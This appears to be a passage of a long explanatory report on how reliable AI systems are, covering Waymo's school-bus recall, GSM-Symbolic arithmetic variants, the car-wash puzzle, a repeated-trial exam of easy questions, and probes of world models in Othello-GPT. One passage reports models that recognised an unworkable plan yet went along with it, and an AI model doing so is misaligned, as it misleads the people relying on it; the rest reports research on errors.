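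Others want a separate standard for failures that nobody can predict. The school-bus violations are a good argument for one. None caused a collision, so they didn't raise Waymo's injury rate, but each put children at risk where the law requires traffic to stop for them. Correlated failure is a second argument, because a low injury rate under last year's software doesn't limit the harm a bad release could do next month.

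Waymo's injury record is strong enough to justify letting its cars drive in the cities where it has been measured, but it doesn't show what the company should do about a known fault that every car shares. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads only during school pickup and drop-off, which would have kept most of the benefit. Waymo declined and said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

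Waymo doesn't rely on the average alone either. It says it decides whether its cars are safe enough through a separate review of possible hazards before each release, not through its crash comparison. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally and still decided on a recall. A separate standard could reasonably require a company to find a fault shared by its cars quickly, restrict the cars where the fault is dangerous, and prove that the repair worked. Waymo began its repair about six weeks after the first known school-bus failure, and a year later NHTSA was still investigating whether the repair had worked.

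## School arithmetic problems with small changes in the wording

Researchers can change one detail of a school arithmetic problem and get a language model's new answer in seconds, whereas a rare fault in a driverless car may take millions of miles to appear. Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported that two language models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. One of them was o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason through problems step by step.

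### How a language model writes an answer

As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, a language model writes by predicting one token at a time. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) A program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

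P(answer | question) = P(token₁ | question) × P(token₂ | question, token₁) × …

The program can either always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

Writing out its working helps a model because everything it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. After "44 + 58 + 88 =", the answer 190 is much more probable than straight after the question. But mistakes carry forward in the same way. Once o1-mini had written that 88 − 5 = 83, it added 83 to the other two days' kiwis, and it did that sum correctly.

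### New numbers, extra steps and irrelevant details

The kiwi problem is a variation on the problems in GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, which require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of the test problems right.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested how much such scores depended on the exact questions. They turned 100 of the test problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible (for example, a number of toys has to be whole). They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions.

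They also wrote harder versions with extra steps. In one problem, a phone call gets cheaper per minute after the first 10 minutes. The hardest version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as the size of five kiwis. The researchers tested 25 models and showed each one eight solved problems before every question. The table gives the results for six of the models.

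| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

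The extra clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so the small models' lower scores on them aren't surprising. The irrelevant details leave the calculation unchanged, yet they lowered every model's score. Even o1-preview, the strongest model, lost almost 19 points. In one problem, the question is how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and gave $261.90.

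Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail, but most of the models still used the detail when it appeared. The researchers conclude that the models match a question to solution steps from their training rather than reasoning formally. For example, the models often turned any mention of a discount into a multiplication, whatever the context.

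### Whether the drops were real

The drop from new names and numbers is much less certain than the drop from irrelevant details. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it striking that a model's score varied between sets of 100 questions built from the same templates. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors replied, in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, that some variation is unavoidable. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

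√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / 100)

For Gemma2-9b, which averaged 79.1%, this comes to 4.1 percentage points. The actual figure was 3.0, so the scores varied less than this simple model predicts.

The 100 original problems are also a small sample. A model that scores 85% on them could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 77% to 91%. According to the ICLR Blogposts article, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful, because the published scores for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b on the new questions are identical to those of their instruction-trained versions. All 25 models did significantly worse when the questions included an irrelevant detail.

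In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most drops of the first kind are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who has understood a problem should solve it again when only the names change, so chance should play almost no part. They found that Gemma2-9b sometimes solved a problem but failed when the names were changed. Their argument is reasonable for changed names but weaker for changed numbers, because some sums are harder than others for people too.

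The new numbers were often larger. One original problem has 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and her co-authors estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is not far from the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama3-8b-instruct, however, the estimated difference was less than one point.

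Harder arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the whole drop for Gemma2-9b either. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If an answer contains four equations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight showed a statistically significant change, when chance alone would produce about one. For four of the eight, the larger numbers were enough to explain the change. For two others, Gemma-2-9b and the mathematics model Mathstral, the drop disappeared when the researchers reworded the solutions in the eight solved examples. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two drops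 to patterns the models had learned in training.

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered the scores of some small models, but for different reasons in different models, so the result is poor evidence for a general claim about how language models reason.

### Contamination and fresh questions

Contamination could also explain lower scores on new questions. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems may well be in the models' training data. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems it has never seen and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. Its score is

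0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 80% = 85%

The model would score 80% on new problems of the same difficulty, and the 5-point gap would reveal the contamination. The gap wouldn't mean that the model can only recite answers, since it would still solve four out of five new problems.

The comparison works only if the fresh problems are as hard as the old ones. The rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, was slightly harder than the original. GSM-Symbolic has larger numbers, so a lower score could come from contamination, harder sums or both. Changing only the names keeps the sums the same, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores then stayed closer to those on the original problems. But a model that has memorised a problem may still recognise it with new names, so this test could miss contamination.

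A more reliable method is to write new problems from scratch. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of problems that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well as on GSM8K. The researchers kept GSM1k private to keep it out of training data, which also makes the result harder for others to check.

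### Whether the extra detail is irrelevant

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which reports new tests from March 2026, argues that most of the drop on GSM-NoOp occurs because a reader might reasonably assume that a problem wouldn't mention five small kiwis unless they mattered. Apple never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so other researchers cannot test later models on the same items. For the new tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a detail meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and GPT-5.5 judged whether it was.

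GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 usable questions. It rejected one in which three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change his total. It accepted one in which four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original research. On the 117 accepted questions, it fell by between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Better models can't fully explain the smaller drop, because the GPT-4o tested was the August 2024 version. Even that older model usually ignored a detail when it was clearly irrelevant.

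However, if language models tend to treat any extra detail as relevant, a language model used as the filter's judge may reject the questions that would expose this tendency. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 each last month. Most people would probably ignore last month's price if they were asked for today's cost, and o1-preview made a very similar mistake with Liam's school supplies. There was also no significant drop with a less strict judge, which kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-5.5's choices.

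Neither team gave its questions to people. Testing a class of schoolchildren could show how many people subtract the small kiwis, and without that comparison it is hard to say how unusual the error is. Liam's case is clearer, because the question asks what he should pay now. The models of 2024 therefore made some errors that ambiguity doesn't explain, but drops of 20 to 65 points probably exaggerate how often.

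### Why common answers come more easily

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer a more general explanation of errors like these. Language models first learn to predict internet text, so the researchers expected them to do better when the task or the correct answer is common in that text, even if the task has only one right answer.

The main example is a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and the reader shifts the letters back to decode it. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers but rarely use any other. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who can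 decode one can decode the other, because the method is the same.

The content of the message matters too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

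P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right is how well a message fits the coded letters, and the second is how common the message is. A perfect decoder would give every wrong message a fit of zero, so it wouldn't matter how common the messages were. With an imperfect decoder, it can matter. Suppose the letters favour a rare name over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common name appears 20 times as often in text. The common name is then 5 times as likely. GPT-4 made an error of this kind when it decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it calculated these two factors, but they don't claim that the network actually calculates them.

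Arithmetic gives similar results. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32. This formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is common on the internet. GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

The kiwi error may have the same cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which a remark like the one about the small kiwis required subtraction. If so, subtracting is a shortcut like identifying cows by the grass around them. It usually works, and training on ordinary problems does not correct it.

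A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to solve problems as well as to predict text. The model did much better on rare tasks than earlier models. For instance, it was 99.9% accurate at making acronyms from the second letters of words, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. For ciphers and acronyms, it wrote far more for the rare version of the task than for the common one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same on both. Training for reasoning had therefore reduced the effect of probability without removing it, at least in this 2024 model.

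In 2025, researchers disagreed about how well such reasoning models cope with longer problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested them on puzzles of increasing size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Alex Lawsen replied that the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs, so the longest solutions could not fit within the models' output limits. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Later that year, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests on both puzzles. Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles once the impossible ones were removed, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, which takes only 255 moves. So the river-crossing failures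 were mostly a fault of the test, while the output limit explains only part of the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi. These results describe the models of 2025 and are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### The same question in several wordings

People phrase the same request in many ways, but a benchmark uses only one wording of each question. In October 2026 Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured how much this matters on six benchmarks, including GSM8K. One language model reworded the questions, and the researchers kept only the versions that two other models and a separate program accepted as having the same meaning. For each question they calculated what they call its accessibility:

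accessibility = wordings answered correctly / wordings tested

A question is reliable for a model if the model got every tested wording right (an accessibility of 1), and latent if it got at least one right. The GSM8K part tested 21 models on 902 questions, typically in seven wordings each.

| GSM8K questions answered correctly | Median of 21 models |
|---|---|
| In the benchmark's own wording | 93.8% |
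| In every wording tested | 77.8% |
| In at least one wording | 97.8% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the three need not come from the same model. The models ranged from small ones, such as Phi-1.5 and the smallest Qwen3, to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-Mini. None used a "thinking" mode, in which a model works through the problem at length in writing before it answers. The figures therefore don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

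The gap between 93.8% and 77.8% also overstates the effect of wording somewhat. When Faghih and colleagues gave four models the same questions twice, with greedy decoding, between 1.2% and 2.3% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Some rewordings may also have changed the question. People who checked a sample of the GSM8K rewordings disagreed with the automatic judgement in 2.3% of cases. At that rate, about 13% of questions with six rewordings would have at least one doubtful version. Many doubtful versions would still have the same answer, but the true share of questions answered reliably could be a few points higher than 77.8%.

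Wording has an effect of its own, however. In a smaller experiment, four models answered questions from three benchmarks, with each question put in seven wordings and each wording asked five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings of a question disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording.

A wrong answer to one version of a problem is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to solve it. Of the GSM8K questions that a typical model got wrong in the original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording. Of those it originally got right, it got 18% wrong in at least one other wording. Mitchell's argument requires errors that persist across rewordings, or at least an explanation of why a model's ability should depend so much on the wording.

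Thinking modes don't always make a model more consistent. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off and on. On GSM8K, turning it on raised the average reliable share from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the share fell from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy on the original wording fell by only 3 points.

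## Easy questions asked many times

In early 2026 people began asking chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many chatbots advised walking. Metz (2026) reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, had found the same error in a question about a repair shop.

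In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 42 wrongly chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right and 15 were right only sometimes, so the single try was often misleading. Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten later tries but chose "walk" each time.

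A survey company also asked 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, so Wunderlich concludes that it was about as reliable as the average person. But GPT-5 gave ten answers and each person gave only one. The survey result could mean that 71.5% of people would always choose "drive" and the rest never would, or that everyone had a 71.5% chance of choosing it on each try. In the first case 71.5% of people would be right ten times in a row, but in the second only 3.5% would.

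Newer models usually get the question right. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered "drive" on a public site where Opper, the company behind Wunderlich's test, records many models' answers to the same question. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 later gave the same answer. Each result is a single answer, so it doesn't show how often that model is right. In another Opper session, Claude Opus 4.7 voted "walk", but its explanation concluded that the car must go too. It probably wrote the vote before the explanation, so the reasoning couldn't affect the vote.

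Some of the improvement may be due to the puzzle appearing in the models' training data. A response from Claude Fable 5 described the puzzle as "a classic trick question". In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that the puzzle no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit.

New questions with the same kind of trap are a better test. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, compiled 1,145 requests based on plans that can't work, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. GPT-5.5 pointed out the problem and declined to go along in 45.5% of cases. In another 21.7% it noticed the problem but went along anyway. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. These rates are a poor guide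 to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests to make models fail.

The models often had the knowledge they needed, and usually showed it when Wu and colleagues asked without the misleading details. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 tries at the plain car-wash question, but right in 85% of tries when instructions made it state the situation and the goal first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 tries with such instructions alone. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts, it was right in 30% of tries with one and 0% with another. So a model that advises walking may well know that the car has to be at the car wash, but fail to use that knowledge.

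### How Google DeepMind built its exam

One puzzle can't show how common such errors are. On 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions that they built in four steps.

1. They wrote questions that test a single skill, need only common sense or perception, and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This left 321 questions.
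2. For each question they wrote four variants, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture. They kept a variant only if it made at least one model fail, this time out of seven. They could do this for 315 of the questions.
3. Four people answered each original question. If fewer than three got it right, the researchers dropped the whole family, meaning the question and its variants.
4. Reviewers removed another 115 families because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. They also dropped one variant from each remaining family.

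The result was 136 families of four questions. In one family, each question shows coloured lettering and asks for the colours of certain letters, such as the third letter of each word. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without web search or other tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers.

### Right at least once and right every time

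The exam uses two opposite measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are. Suppose a model gets *c* of its six tries at a question right. If someone picks four of the six at random, then

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *a*, which is zero if *a* is less than four. C(6, 4) is 15.

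| Right answers in six tries | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If one of six answers is wrong, pass@4 stays at 100% but pass^4 falls to a third. Pass@4 suits tasks where someone can check the answers and keep a good one, such as searching for a proof, while pass^4 suits tasks where nobody checks.

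The family versions combine the four questions in a family:

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − pass@4 of question 1) × … × (1 − pass@4 of question 4)

family pass^4 = pass^4 of question 1 × … × pass^4 of question 4

Family pass@4 is therefore the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries, four at each of four questions, and family pass^4 is the chance of getting all 16 right.

Small error rates add up quickly under the strict measures. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each try, and its failures are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, and 16 times in a row is 0.97¹⁶, or 61.4%. The last column of the next table shows the result of the second calculation using each model's pass@1.

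| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if all failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
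| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The first five models' average of 85.8% on family pass^4 is far above what independent failures would produce.

### Failures that cluster on certain questions

The models score higher than they would if their failures were independent, because the failures cluster on certain questions. Two models could both be right 97% of the time, one with a 3% chance of failing each try at any question, and the other always answering the same 97 questions out of 100 correctly and failing the other three. The first model would get all four tries right 88.5% of the time (pass^4) and at least one right almost 100% of the time (pass@4). The second would score 97% on both.

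GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the second model. Its pass@1, pass^4 and pass@4 (97.9%) are within half a point of each other, so it fails nearly the same questions every time. Other models are more mixed. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

If failures are independent, a user can ask each question three times and take the majority answer, which raises 97% accuracy to 99.7%. If failures cluster on particular questions, the majority answer is still wrong on those questions. But clustered failures are easier to find, because a tester needs to ask each question only once.

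Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that errors clustered strongly in 150 tasks that required a model to call the right software function. They ran each task ten times at a setting that removes most of the randomness. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 28 tasks all ten times, and its result varied on only four. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as putting labels around the request, hardly affected its average score, but the reported variation implies that about 3 to 4% of its results changed from one version of the prompt to another. The clusters therefore depend partly on the exact prompt, as they do when researchers reword arithmetic problems.

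The exam's families show this too. Failing one of the four questions in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the skill should fail all four. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four correctly in 80.5% of families (its family pass^4), compared with the 77.4% expected if its results on the four questions were unrelated. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question.

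Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. All 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three variants combined. The researchers had checked that the question was clear and that the reference answer was right, but some feature of that variant must make it hard for models, as the fraction 2/7 did in the juggler problem. A user who checks one company's model against another's will therefore catch fewer errors than if the models' errors were independent.

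Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to answer these questions, partly because family pass@4 is close to 100% for all of them. That figure is weak evidence, since a model needs only one right answer in 16 tries to pass a family. A model that guessed correctly one time in five would pass 97% of families. The pattern within families is better evidence for their view. But GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2% of the questions wrong on all four tries, so it may be unable to answer some of them.

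### Errors in reading pictures

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the models' wrong answers, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% is partly due to the make-up of the exam, because 58% of the questions include an image, but those questions also produced at least twice as many wrong answers per question as those without.

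Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to about one in six wrong answers. In another 8%, as in the car-wash error, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose main condition the researchers had changed.

Extra reasoning helped least with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Reasoning can catch a slip in a procedure, but a model that has miscounted the mugs in a picture will probably reason from the wrong number.

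### Ordinary use and human consistency

The exam's error rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had failed. If the models they used for filtering answered 990 of 1,000 easy questions without an error, the exam would contain only the other ten. A later model that scored 97% on the exam and answered all 990 discarded questions correctly would score 99.97% on the original thousand.

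But the researchers didn't filter the questions using the models that scored best. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected. The exam is therefore good evidence that new models still fail some of the easy questions that older models failed, but not of how often users will encounter such questions.

The comparison with people is weaker. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent people are, because each person answered an original question only once and nobody answered the variants. On the questions kept in the exam, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than any of the five best models scored on a single try. That figure may be too high, because the researchers had removed the questions that two or more of the same four people got wrong.

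If people found the variants as hard as the originals, their family pass^4 could be anywhere from about 21% to 90.8%. The low figure assumes all their errors are independent (0.908¹⁶), and the high figure assumes they all fall in the same families. Even the high figure is slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models. People would probably do better with more care, since the reviewer attributed all their errors on these questions to the people themselves rather than to faults in the questions. They also had to work without calculators.

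The exam gives better evidence that models make different errors from people. Across all the candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions (76%). The models' best and worst categories were reversed on the final set of original questions, where they scored 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions and 83% on vision. Some human errors would look odd in a machine. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

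### How large the errors are

All these measures count an answer as either right or wrong. In about 40% of cases where a model failed an exam question, its answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one. Two studies from 2026 measured the size of errors in data analysis and reached different conclusions about whether people or AI systems make the extreme ones.

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues used a 2016 competition in which teams of PhD-level statisticians wrote programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The teams had instructions but no access to the data. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, and collected 20 programs from it.

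Three of the programs didn't run. Eight did about as well as the middle of the human field, and none matched the best teams. For the two worst, the typical error, calculated as a root mean square, was more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome. (Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.)

A few datasets may account for nearly all of that error. If a program makes one enormous error *E* in 7,700 datasets and is nearly right on the rest, its average error is about *E*/7,700 and its root mean square error is about *E*/√7,700, which is 88 times as large. For the two worst programs this ratio was about 83 and 64, which would fit one or two disastrous datasets each, so they may have worked tolerably on nearly all the others.

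In *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld reports the opposite pattern in finance. Before the current AI systems existed, 164 teams of researchers each estimated six yearly trends from the same sample of data. Menkveld and two colleagues gave AI systems the same instructions and compared 158 AI estimates with the human ones. Some human estimates were below −100,000% a year, but no AI estimate was that extreme. Menkveld calls this a "benevolent" AI error because it removes a bias in the human results.

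| | Perrett and colleagues | Menkveld |
|---|---|---|
| People | Teams of statisticians in a competition | 164 teams of finance researchers |
| AI | 20 programs from one model | 158 estimates |
| Task | One program for 7,700 datasets | Six trends in one sample |
| Standard | The known true effect | The human estimates |
| Extreme results | From AI | From people |

One difference between the studies is that the program has to handle 7,700 unseen datasets, any of which could expose a fault in its code, while the finance teams all worked on the same sample. Menkveld's published comparison also replaces the raw estimates with results recalculated from a few main decisions in the analysis. This would probably remove most coding mistakes and leave differences in method. An unusual method could still produce an extreme estimate without any fault in the code, because percentage changes can become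 enormous when a method divides by a number close to zero.

The people differed too. The statisticians were competing on accuracy, and a team could test its program on invented data before entering it. Perrett and colleagues compared all 17 of the model's programs that ran, not just the best ones. The finance teams were estimating trends whose true values nobody knew, so they had no correct answers to test against.

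The most extreme errors may be the least dangerous, since anyone who saw an effect of 100 billion standard deviations would reject it. Perrett and colleagues found another fault that is harder to notice. Each program also had to give a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but for nearly all of the model's programs, the range contained it less often. Many human entries had the same fault, usually to a smaller degree.

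## What networks trained on games, maps and sums represent inside

An error rate shows how often a network is wrong, but not how it gets its answers. One network may have a world model, an internal representation of how its domain works that it uses to predict or plan. Another may have a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb, each of which works in some situations. Both could score equally well on a test and then fail on different cases. To tell them apart, researchers train small networks on domains whose rules are fully known, then examine the networks' internal workings.

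### A network that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The 15 puzzle is a 4-by-4 grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model only on this puzzle in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*. Each training example contained 16 tokens for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop to mark the puzzle as solved. A conventional program produced a million solutions from random starting boards, and the model learned to predict the next token.

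The trained network solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

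Bhatia attributes this to random boards almost always being well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million random boards probably include none. The 3,000 test boards also lacked boards that close to solved, so the 99.9% score did not reveal the problem.

Still, the training data did contain nearly solved boards, because every solution passes through a board one move from solved. The network usually handles that board correctly when its own moves have led there, but fails when it starts from the same arrangement. A person who knows the puzzle would see the two cases as identical, because only the current arrangement matters. The network's next move must also depend on something else.

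### Probes and interventions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier used to predict a fact from these activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. Researchers train the probe on examples where they know the fact and test it on new ones. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

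A successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds. The information may be present without affecting the output, just as chest X-rays could have revealed which hospital they came from without that affecting the network's output. A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so researchers need to compare a probe's accuracy on a trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one.

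An intervention is a better test. Researchers change the network's activations to represent a different fact, let it finish its calculation, and check whether the output is right for the new fact. If it is, the network was using that representation.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

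The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the researchers also trained a copy without the games that start with one particular first move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe read the state of each square (empty, black or white) with an error rate of 1.7% in the best layer, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc. Judged against the legal moves on the altered board, the network's predictions then averaged 0.12 errors per position. They would have averaged 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, so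 the network wasn't just relying on similar positions from its training.

The representation was simpler than it first seemed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes were right for 99.6% of squares when they looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for black and white were right for only 75%, because black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a weighted sum can't easily reverse its meaning every turn. Storing the board as "mine" and "yours" also makes sense for predicting moves, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

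A linear representation is easy to edit. If x is the list of activations and d is the direction that stands for "mine" on a certain square, then

x′ = x + α × d

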